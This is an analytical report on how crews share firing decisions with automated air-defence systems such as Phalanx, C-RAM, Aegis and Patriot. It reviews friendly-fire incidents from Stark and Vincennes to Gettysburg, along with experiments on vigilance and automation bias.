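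Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, gave a different account three days after the attack. He told reporters that the crew were switching Phalanx from manual to automatic when the first missile hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. Sharp's contrary finding rests on formal hearings held later. Brindel also said he was in the ship's control room, but the investigation found that he was in his cabin until the missile struck.

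Accounts also differed on whether the gun had worked properly. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* cited unnamed officials who said that even in manual mode, Phalanx should have sounded an alarm. Stand-by mode might explain why it didn't, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, a 1988 analysis of the attack, maintained that the gun also searches for targets in that mode. The investigation found that a badly connected wire had intermittently caused the gun to fail one of its tests, and the crew had not fired it for training or calibration since 22 March. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, Brindel later blamed the ship's radars and electronics. Sharp nevertheless concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used the system properly.

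Brindel normally avoided automatic mode because the gun might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. This was a reasonable concern in the Gulf. The U.S. Naval Institute counted 330 Iraqi missions of this type in the previous nine months, and Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day. But an aircraft had to come close before Phalanx would fire. The crew had expected the Mirage to pass 4 nautical miles (about 7,400 metres) away, about twice the range at which the later Block 1 version engages a threat (3,600 metres).

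Automatic mode alone might not have saved the ship, either. The missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow. Stark's Phalanx was near the stern, facing backwards, and could turn 150 degrees to either side, so it could only just point in that direction. The U.S. Naval Institute thought the gun might have stopped both missiles if the crew had put it in automatic and also turned the ship's side towards the attacker, but Stark never changed course. Three days earlier, the destroyer USS Coontz had turned broadside, readied a missile and armed its decoys when an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles.

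Stark's crew had several minutes to man the console, change the gun's mode and turn the ship, even though an Exocet at 600 miles per hour takes only about 20 seconds to fly from 9,100 to 3,600 metres. They had not recognised that they were under attack, and the gun was set to do nothing until they did. The attack is nevertheless often cited as an example of humans being too slow to stop a missile.

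### USS Jarrett, 1991

Jarrett, another American frigate, was escorting the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, an article from the defence news site TWZ, describes how a false alarm led to friendly fire. The British destroyer HMS Exeter saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that produce false radar echoes to lure missiles away.

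The chaff fell between the two American ships. Jarrett's Phalanx, which the crew had already set to engage automatically, locked onto the chaff and fired. Four of its rounds struck Missouri, but nobody on board was hurt. Missouri was two to three nautical miles away, well beyond the gun's effective range but within reach of stray rounds, which can travel about 5,500 metres.

Some accounts place this during a real attack earlier that day, when Iraq launched two Silkworm missiles. TWZ identifies it as a separate alarm later in the afternoon. The difference matters for judging automatic mode, because a few stray rounds might be acceptable for a chance of stopping a missile, but there was no missile to stop if TWZ is right.

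The people on the ships made the first mistake, but the gun received no information about their reasoning and could not adjust when the alarm proved false. It also had no record that Missouri had just launched chaff in that direction. A sailor in manual mode might have known about the chaff and held fire, but might also have approved the gun's recommendation to fire after just hearing a missile warning.

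### Yugiri, 1996

Five years later, a Phalanx shot down an American aircraft after a person gave the order to fire. On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising gunnery about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii with a US Navy A-6 Intruder, a two-seat attack jet towing a target on a cable. Yugiri's Phalanx either locked onto the A-6 from the start or first tracked the target and then followed the cable up to the aircraft. Both crew members ejected safely.

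The investigation concluded that Yugiri's gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the A-6 had left the area that the gun could engage. The officer knew that a friendly aircraft was there, information that Phalanx lacks. The officer authorised shooting at the target, but the tracking system determined what the rounds hit, and it could select the wrong object while the A-6 was still in that area.

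A person can therefore approve an attack and still have little control over what the weapon attacks. Keeping the A-6 out of the gun's range would have removed the danger, no matter how the computer tracked the target.

### USS Gravely, 2024

On 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. It came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. No one was hurt. This was the first time a Phalanx had destroyed a Houthi missile.

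At 300 metres per second, a missile covers the last mile in just over five seconds. Either the gun was in manual mode and an operator had to be at the panel, ready to act almost immediately, or it was in automatic mode and somebody had already accepted the risk that it might fire at the wrong object. Whichever mode it was in, Gravely's crew had the gun ready, while Stark's crew did not have theirs ready.

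These cases are not enough to reliably estimate how often either kind of mistake happens, because investigators and journalists cover accidents and near misses but not the times a gun correctly ignores an airliner. No one publishes how many hours ships spend in automatic mode, either. Equipment failures also cause missed shots in any mode. NavWeaps cites a navy database that put Phalanx's availability at only 72 to 81 per cent in the late 1990s.

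### Defending bases on land

In 2004 the US Army asked for a way to protect its troops in Iraq from rockets and mortars. The result was C-RAM, short for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar, which puts a Phalanx on a trailer and connects it to other radars and an alarm system. The first two arrived in Iraq in May 2005.

Separate radars first detect the incoming shell and calculate where it came from. A fire-control system then predicts its path, sounds alarms, turns on warning lights and sends the gun a direction to search. The warnings are useful even when the gun doesn't fire, because soldiers can take cover. Time is short because the gun must open fire seconds before its rounds can reach the shell. One type of C-RAM round takes 3.69 seconds to travel 2,000 metres, according to NavWeaps.

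A shell is easier to identify than an aircraft because it follows a curved path set largely by gravity, and the radars can trace that path back to its starting point. Knowing the starting point can also help distinguish enemy mortar fire from shells that friendly troops fire out of the base.

Other aircraft nearby are the greater difficulty. Helicopters and transport aircraft may land at the base all day, often flying low and close to the gun. An aircraft is in danger if it flies near the line between the gun and a shell, even if it looks nothing like a shell. Closed-loop spotting doesn't prevent this, because it measures how far the rounds pass from the target and takes no account of anything beyond it. Operators therefore need to know where friendly aircraft are and keep the gun from firing in their direction. Aircraft can also stay out of certain areas, as British fighters did over the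 gun belt in 1944, but a base under fire can't always close its own runway.

The rounds can also hurt people on the ground. On ships, Phalanx fires solid metal rounds, which fall into the sea if they miss. C-RAM fires explosive rounds that self-destruct after a miss so that they don't fall on the base or nearby homes. This reduces the danger on the ground, but the rounds can still hit an aircraft before they self-destruct.

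C-RAM has worked in combat, but there is little public evidence of how well. In 2008 a spokesman for Raytheon, its manufacturer, said the guns had defeated 105 attacks, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of attacks that got through. In 2020 Taiwan decided not to buy three of the systems after the Pentagon said it had no evaluation data for them, according to Defense Industry Daily. Taiwan also wanted to defend whole airfields, and each gun protects only a small area.

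### Newer uses

The navy still describes the gun's purpose in much the same way. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the navy's weapons centre at Dahlgren, describes a system built to respond automatically, faster than a human can react. The changes it lists are the centre's work to integrate Phalanx upgrades with the Aegis combat system, which coordinates a ship's other defences, and the navy's use of the mounting for lasers and for a missile launcher called SeaRAM.

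SeaRAM keeps Phalanx's sensors but replaces the gun with 11 longer-range missiles. This gives the ship a chance to stop a fast missile earlier, but it also puts more of the surrounding airspace within reach of an automatic weapon.

The current version of the gun can now also counter small fast boats, helicopters and drones, according to the U.S. Navy's fact file. Unlike a missile's speed, theirs does not distinguish them from harmless traffic, because a fishing boat or a civilian helicopter may move just as fast. But a drone flying at 50 metres per second takes almost two minutes to travel from the range at which the gun ranks a threat to the range at which it engages, so the crew has time to look at the drone through the infrared camera and try to establish whose it is. Manual mode is therefore much less of a disadvantage against a single slow drone than against a missile, unless several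 drones arrive together or a missile comes in behind them.

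## How do Aegis and Patriot share decisions with their crews, and what went wrong?

Aegis defends US Navy cruisers and destroyers, and the US Army uses Patriot to defend troops, bases and cities. Their long range often gives crews minutes to judge an aircraft, but it also endangers more airliners and friendly jets. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet. The evidence mostly supports the view that the Patriot crews deferred to the system. Writers on autonomous weapons often describe the Vincennes case the same way, but the ship's computer recorded the airliner's altitude correctly and the crew reported it wrongly.

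### Who has to act in each mode

Aegis connects a radar that can track many aircraft at once to computers, display screens and missile launchers. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) describes four modes. In semi-automatic mode, people work with the computer to judge when to shoot and at what. In automatic special, they set priorities beforehand, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to apply them. In automatic mode, the computer keeps the crew informed but works without them. In casualty mode, it does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit. The crew can override the computer in all four modes.

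Hawley, a psychologist who has studied Patriot since the late 1970s, describes two modes for the system in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise an attack before Patriot fires. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The radar and computer detect and classify objects in both modes, and an operator can still abort a missile in flight.

| Mode | What the crew must do | If the crew does nothing |
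|---|---|---|
| Aegis semi-automatic | Choose the target with the computer's help and order the shot | No shot |
| Aegis automatic special | Set priorities beforehand, then stop any wrong attack | The computer attacks by those priorities |
| Aegis automatic | Watch, and stop any wrong attack | The computer attacks |
| Aegis casualty | Stop any wrong attack, probably while the ship is in grave danger | The computer attacks whatever it calculates is necessary to save the ship |
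| Patriot semi-automatic | Authorise each attack | No shot |
| Patriot automatic | Stop any wrong attack | Patriot fires |

The crew is therefore in the loop in the two semi-automatic modes and on the loop in the others.

An Aegis crew can also control the system more finely by entering rules for the computer to apply. Under one rule on Vincennes, the computer would label an unknown aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 nautical miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. No airliner in service over the Gulf could have met those conditions.

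Patriot's automatic mode gave operators much less choice. Hawley complains that it had few points at which they could influence an attack without stopping it. Patriot's engineers had adapted the control logic from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that operated briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, the computer controlled most of the battle. This made sense at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit, but Patriot covers lower and busier airspace. Hawley also calls the software "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

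### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the loss of the airliner almost second by second. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, compared the crew's testimony with the magnetic tapes on which Vincennes recorded its radar data and most of its operators' button presses.

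On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats, one of which had fired on Vincennes's helicopter. At 10:17 Iranian time, an Airbus A300 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai as Iran Air Flight 655. Bandar Abbas was both a civilian and a military airfield, and Iran had moved F-14 fighters there the week before. Vincennes's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming from Iran. The ship's crew had an airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late.

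At about 10:20, the sailor in charge of identification reported that the aircraft had answered the ship's coded radio challenge as an Iranian F-14 would. Aircraft answer these challenges in several modes. Both airliners and military aircraft use Mode III, but a Mode II answer suggested a military aircraft. The tapes show only Mode III answers from the airliner. Fogarty's explanation was that the sailor had selected the airliner on his screen while it was near Bandar Abbas and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. His device did not follow the aircraft and stayed set to receive answers from around the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals much further than normal.

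The report of an F-14 spread over the crew's headsets, and an operator attached an "F-14" tag to the aircraft on the large shared screen. Captain Will Rogers told his superiors that he intended to shoot the aircraft at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. They agreed but told him to warn it first. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

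Vincennes sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. The pilot never answered, and Fogarty thought he was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to be listening. Meanwhile, one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the gunboats, and the turn threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the combat information centre.

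The aircraft was 20 nautical miles from the ship at about 10:22, but Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. At about 10:23:45, when the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was losing height. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first such report, Rogers decided to fire, and he turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 10:24:43, when it was 8 nautical miles away and still climbing.

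Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, far longer than a Phalanx operator has against a missile, but he spent much of that time directing the fight with the gunboats. He also believed he could not wait much longer, because his missiles became less effective inside 10 nautical miles and the aircraft might carry missiles with a range of up to 13.

Singer says Aegis was in semi-automatic mode that morning, and the recorded button presses fit this. The officer coordinating air defence had to select a weapon and order the engagement, and a second operator had to assign the radar beam that would guide the missiles. The captain, Rogers, had to turn his key before the second operator could authorise firing. The crew had to persist to get Aegis to fire, because the coordinator was inexperienced and repeatedly pressed "engage" when the computer was prompting him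 to select a weapon. The second operator requested the guidance beam more than 20 times without success because the coordinator had not finished his part. The coordinator pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

### The altitude the crew reported

Captain Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards his ship, as an attacking fighter might. The tapes show it climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit. Its speed did rise, but only gradually, to about 385 knots.

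| Distance from Vincennes | Recorded altitude | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | About 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one sailor); 7,700 feet (another) |
| 12 nautical miles | 12,370 feet | Hearing that it had dropped by 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet and falling (one sailor); 7,800 feet (another) |

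Some of the low figures are probably errors of memory. The aircraft passed through 7,800 feet only as it fell, about 33 seconds after the missiles struck. A sailor who looked at his screen then could later have remembered seeing the figure before the launch. But this can't explain why people heard reports of falling altitude before Rogers fired.

Fogarty suggested that the petty officer had either read out only the shrinking distance, which others took for altitude, or confused the two numbers on his screen. Two Navy medical specialists, who arrived after the formal hearings had closed, suggested that he was convinced he was watching an F-14 and, under stress, unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment". Both explanations are plausible but unproven.

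The crew may also have confused the airliner with another aircraft that had been given its old track number. Aegis first labeled the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131 when the nearby frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft under that number. About three minutes later, a British ship sent out 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft roughly 110 nautical miles away. One of Vincennes's operators called up 4474 for five seconds, when the computer showed a speed of 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up between tracks because 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once, but someone could still have looked up the old number. The matching speeds could also be a coincidence.

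The captain's main adviser on air defence had the correct altitude on a small display directly in front of him, but he passed on the petty officer's reports without checking them. He told investigators that he had no reason to doubt the people making them. Vincennes was also sending the correct, rising altitude to other ships by data link.

### Did the crew defer to the computer?

According to Singer, who gives the common account, the computer displayed the airliner with an icon that made it look like an F-14, and the crew trusted the computer over hard data that pointed to a civilian aircraft. He writes that none of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew would challenge the computer. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) also use the case in a wider argument that automation has eroded human control of air defence.

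The tapes and testimony contradict much of this. An operator applied the "assumed enemy" label because of standing orders, and another added the F-14 tag after a colleague's report. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify aircraft types. One officer did suggest that the aircraft was commercial. The Mode III answer did not prove that it was civilian, but the computer recorded it climbing, which was evidence against an attack. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone.

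Poor design is a better supported criticism of the machine. The identification device kept picking up signals from the airfield after the selected aircraft had left. The large screen could not show altitude as it changed, so someone had to compare successive readings on a smaller display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The large screen also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. The airliner was about three nautical miles from the centre, well inside the airway, but Rogers counted its distance from the line as suspicious. *Machine Failing* (2024), which also examines the Patriot cases, argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software help cause such accidents. Even Crowe, who maintained that Aegis had worked as designed, recommended a display that showed whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

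The crew's false version nevertheless became the first public account. Crowe at first announced that the aircraft had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. When Fogarty's findings began to leak, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the sailors had misread good radar data. The Navy was investigating itself and had reason to protect an expensive new system, but readings from USS Sides supported the tapes on the aircraft's climb and identification code. The tapes are weaker evidence of what the captain and his adviser were looking at, because investigators could not recover what the two had done at their displays.

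Investigators also disagreed about whether the altitude error was decisive. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe considered this unlikely, because a climbing aircraft could still have attacked and Rogers had other reasons for suspicion. The aircraft had not answered a warning and was flying directly towards the ship, which was in a gunfight with Iranian boats.

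The captain of USS Sides judged the same aircraft harmless to his own ship because of where it would pass, the lack of fighter radar signals and his knowledge of how Iranian F-14s operated. Two of his crew recognised it as a passenger flight. This shows people could identify it correctly with similar information. But unlike Vincennes, Sides was not in the airliner's path or fighting gunboats.

### How the Army came to use automatic mode

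When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use its automatic mode. Hawley had worked on the studies behind this instruction, which found the mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. The Army changed its view because ballistic missiles arrive so quickly, and intercepting them takes so many calculations, that a person cannot direct each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles.

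Experts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped, but the Army came home confident in it. Hawley reports that despite stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army relied increasingly on automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning that people are poor at supervising automation, but he failed to persuade the officers and engineers who developed the system and its training to be more cautious.

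### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

Three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew therefore believed that a missile was heading for them, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

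A British board of inquiry found that several safeguards had failed together. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to include a descending jet. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably stopped working, and the battery lacked the codes for one of the modes it could have used to check. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so it knew less than it should have about the surrounding traffic. The crew had about one minute to decide. They had trained to recognise general types of threat, but had not concentrated on the threats in Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

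The battery's mode is less certain than many accounts imply. The British inquiry describes a crew deciding to fire, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Hawley blames the 2003 losses on the Army's use of automatic mode, and writes that batteries could "remain" in it after the Tornado was lost, which suggests that they were already using it. He does not explicitly state this battery's setting. If the crew approved the attack, they were in the loop but approved a mistake that began with the computer's classification.

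### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system fired, so they had crews leave the computer in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no missile could leave until someone returned a launcher to ready. This put a person back in the loop, using a switch that was not designed for the purpose.

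Ten days later, a battery's radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for a possible attack. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know about the setting or forgot it in the rush.

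The Patriot missile flew towards the false track and turned on its seeker to find the target. There was no ballistic missile, but the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 nearby, and the missile destroyed it, killing the pilot.

Singer writes that Patriot classified both lost aircraft as Iraqi rockets. This is close to what happened to the Tornado, but in Hawley's account the ground system did not misidentify the F/A-18. It targeted a false ballistic missile track, and the interceptor hit the jet by accident. Better identification equipment on the jet would probably not have helped, because the crew were not looking at the jet's track. A ballistic missile cannot answer a radio challenge, so the lack of a reply from the false track would not have seemed suspicious.

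An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight, although it found he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley disagrees and considers the board's judgment hindsight. He doubts that the crew knew they had hit a friendly jet, and argues that they acted as the Army had trained them to.

Hawley gives no figure for the time available, but a rough estimate is possible. A short-range ballistic missile falling at 1,500 metres per second covers 60 kilometres in 40 seconds. In that time, someone at battalion headquarters has to notice the track, question it, give an order and hear back from a battery. Once an interceptor is in flight, there is even less time to abort it. The standby setting was a sensible attempt to gain time, but the "ready" order, which the director meant as preparation, also allowed the computer to fire.

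After this second loss, the Air Force, which controlled the wider air battle, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but getting approval could take longer than a ballistic missile's flight. Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot could engage, so the rule was never tested against one.

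### Trusting a system that is usually right

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It judged the system a substantial success against missiles but found three weaknesses. The radio identification system performed very poorly, the air-defence network gave crews too little knowledge of what was happening around them, and Patriot's operating methods did not suit the war. The Army had trained operators to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but most of what they saw in Iraq was friendly aircraft.

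The board also explained why rare errors mattered. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and there were about 60 Patriot units. If every unit had seen every flight once, there would have been almost 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three false targets. The true number of sightings was surely different, but a test with a few hundred aircraft could easily miss a fault that would kill someone in a war.

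Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, two of which (18 per cent) destroyed friendly aircraft. The error rate across all the aircraft Patriot detected was far lower, because it correctly left thousands alone. A crew who knew only that the system was almost always right about aircraft could therefore trust an individual order to fire far too much.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley replied that more willpower would not solve the problem. People find it hard to watch for a rare fault. When one occurs, they must work out what the computer has been doing before they can decide whether to stop it.

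Training could help with the second difficulty, but Hawley found that the Army had mostly taught fixed drills, which crews passed by completing the steps. Crews had little practice at asking why the computer had classified a track as a missile, or whether other evidence agreed. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Such a crew can still stop an attack, but does not know enough to judge when it should.

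Hawley's judgement deserves weight because he gave the warning 11 years before the losses. But he also had a stake in a view he had long argued for, and two accidents are too few to separate the effects of poor training from those of bad software, missing equipment and haste. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published his account, described the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. Laboratory experiments can test his explanation more directly by measuring automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, over other evidence.

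### How the Navy and the Army prepared their crews

The Navy had prepared Vincennes's crew extensively. Before entering the Gulf, they practised against missiles, small boats and suicide aircraft, and held three exercises on when they could legally fire. In one exercise, 17 aircraft attacked the ship amid ordinary air traffic. Under the captain's standing orders, only he or the tactical action officer, who directed the ship's weapons, could authorise firing.

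This preparation had an important gap because, in the exercise with 17 attackers, the crew told friend from foe mainly by Mode IV, an encrypted identification signal that only friendly military aircraft send. Neither airliners nor Iranian fighters send it, so the method could not distinguish between them. Because the Navy had also sent Vincennes to the Gulf at short notice, the crew missed two exercises designed for ships going there. Rogers then moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where the officer also had to report to headquarters by radio, and a less experienced officer took over the coordinator's console. Fogarty found that the change made it harder for the adviser to assess the aircraft independently.

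The Army's weakness was more basic, because its Patriot courses were short for such a complicated system and its personnel rules moved soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. Patriot crews also had less say over an attack once they chose automatic mode. Hawley contrasts them with "high-reliability organizations" that keep looking for small signs of trouble even when nothing has gone wrong. His examples include the Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, but not Aegis crews.

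The two services also drew different lessons. Crist recommended research into how crews perform under stress, and Crowe wanted clearer displays and a stronger air-defence coordinator. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the Pentagon faulted one officer, Commander Lustig, for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more checks on decisions to fire, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when crews faced something unfamiliar.

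The record, like that of Phalanx, is too limited to show that the Navy's approach is safer. The two services also face different targets, and a later accident on an Aegis ship makes that conclusion harder to defend.

### Gettysburg and Kuwait

On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea as the jet was returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Both crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser had been defending itself and the carrier against Houthi missiles and drones. Press reports also described a second missile that narrowly missed another F/A-18.

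The Navy released its investigation about a year later. It found that the captain was wrong to fire, that he poorly understood what was happening around the ship, and that his team did not correct him. It also criticised how little Gettysburg had trained with the rest of the carrier's group. On Vincennes, too, a person made the decision and the people around him did not correct it. The target was also a returning friendly jet, which is hard to tell from an attacker.

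A larger loss followed in March 2026. US Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks, and that all six crew members had ejected safely. Press reports later said that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired the shots. If those reports are right, the case is not evidence about automated missile batteries. Central Command's announcement was an early statement, not the finding of an inquiry, and Crowe's first description of Iran Air 655 is a good reason to treat such statements cautiously.

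### Did being in the loop produce a different kind of error?

The clearest contrast is between Iran Air 655 and the F/A-18 lost in 2003. On Vincennes, several people wrongly came to believe that the airliner was hostile and worked hard to act on that belief. The Patriot system could shoot down the F/A-18 without anyone believing it was an enemy or deciding to fire, as long as the director overlooked what the computer would do when a launcher became ready.

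A different mode might have helped in both cases, with less automation for Patriot and more for Aegis. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot director would have had to approve an attack on the false track, and he might have used the delay to question it. A fully automatic Aegis might not have attacked the airliner, which was too slow and too low for the labelling rule described earlier. But this depends on what other rules the crew had entered. With a rule to automatically attack anything labelled "assumed enemy" that came within 20 nautical miles, Aegis would have destroyed the airliner sooner.

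The Tornado shootdown is less clear-cut. If the Patriot crew were in semi-automatic mode, the computer made the first mistake and the crew approved it, so both had to be wrong. But the crew's check added little, because they took most of their information from the computer they were meant to be checking. With a minute to act and an apparent missile coming at them, they would probably have let an automatic system fire too.

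The setting therefore changed the last step before the shot more than it changed where the error began. To prevent another shootdown like the Vincennes's, a crew needs clear displays and someone who checks a colleague's report against them. To prevent another F/A-18 loss, operators need to know which mode every battery is in, and an order to prepare must not also release a missile. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed evidence from outside the Patriot system, such as a working identification signal or a call from another unit that a friendly jet was returning.

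## Do supervisors stop a machine when they should?

Supervisors often fail to stop a machine when they should. In experiments, people supervising a machine regularly miss faults that it doesn't report and accept recommendations that other evidence contradicts. Requiring approval helps when the supervisor isn't paying attention, because the weapon does nothing without it. It helps much less when an attentive supervisor believes the machine's mistake. Few experiments have directly compared approving with vetoing, and many of the other experiments used students.

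### Approving and vetoing in drone simulations

Automation researchers call it management by consent when the operator must approve each action, and management by exception when the operator can only veto it. These are levels five and six on a widely used ten-level scale of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without any human input.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) ran the closest test of the difference. Twelve participants controlled one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. They worked by hand, by consent and by exception. The computer's suggestions were always right for some participants and wrong 5 per cent of the time for others, and nobody knew beforehand which kind they had. Consent had some clear performance advantages over manual control and exception. But participants' ratings of their workload, awareness of the situation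 and trust in the computer also depended on the number of drones and the computer's accuracy.

A later simulation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave a more mixed result. Each of 12 participants had one of four levels of computer help while supervising four drones that had to destroy a list of air-defence targets within a time limit. Management by exception, the highest level, produced the best performance on several measures but also more incidents in which a drone killed friendly forces by mistake.

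Management by exception may therefore be faster but more dangerous, as we would expect if operators sometimes fail to object in time. But two experiments with a dozen people each are too small to establish the size of the effect. The operators were also managing several drones at once, while a Phalanx operator has one gun and a few seconds to act. Knowing why supervisors fail helps in judging whether the pattern would hold for the Phalanx.

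### Attention falls during a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed echoes late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank dial, one small step every second. Occasionally it jumped a double step, and the person watching had to press a key. The double steps were easy to see, but there were only 12 in each half hour, at irregular intervals, and the watch lasted two hours.

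People missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour, about 26 per cent in the second, and only slightly more after that. Most of the decline therefore came within the first hour, long before a normal military watch ends.

Mackworth's finding matters for any supervisor who waits for a rare event. But his dial had no alarm, so his test can't show how often an inattentive operator would miss an incoming attack or fail to stop the weapon from making a mistaken one. Phalanx and Patriot alert the operator to a threat, so an operator whose attention has lapsed may still respond, unless the system has failed to detect the threat.

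### People miss what the machine misses and follow its mistakes

Automation bias produces errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong recommendation.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). In a simple flight simulation, eighty students had to keep a marker on target while watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

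When the computer failed to announce an event, students who relied on it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, while students without the computer missed only 3 per cent of the same events. When the gauges contradicted the computer's recommendation, students followed the recommendation 65 per cent of the time. They could have avoided all of these errors by looking at the gauges.

The unaided students did so well partly because the gauges were easy to read. A person couldn't shoot down an Exocet missile by reading gauges, so the result doesn't justify removing the computer from air defence. But it does show that people check less when a computer helps them, so its accuracy isn't simply added to theirs.

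The same problem appeared in research on the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy was developing and that operators could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch as many as 128 in one strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked how much a computer should help an operator choose which missile to send to a new target. They trained 64 engineering students for an hour and a half, then gave them a printed table of missiles and targets and asked them to circle the best missile. Each student did this twice, once with the computer's ranking of the three possible missiles and once without. For half of the students, the computer's first choice was wrong because it could not take an intelligence report into account.

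The ranking made the students significantly faster whether or not it was right, but did not make them significantly more accurate overall. They chose the wrong missile more often when the ranking was wrong. But the students with a wrong ranking also had an extra report to consider, which may have made their task harder, so this is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Cummings and Guerlain said that the test did not establish the cause. They still decided that the next version of the display should find every missile that could reach the target and let the operator choose among them without a recommendation.

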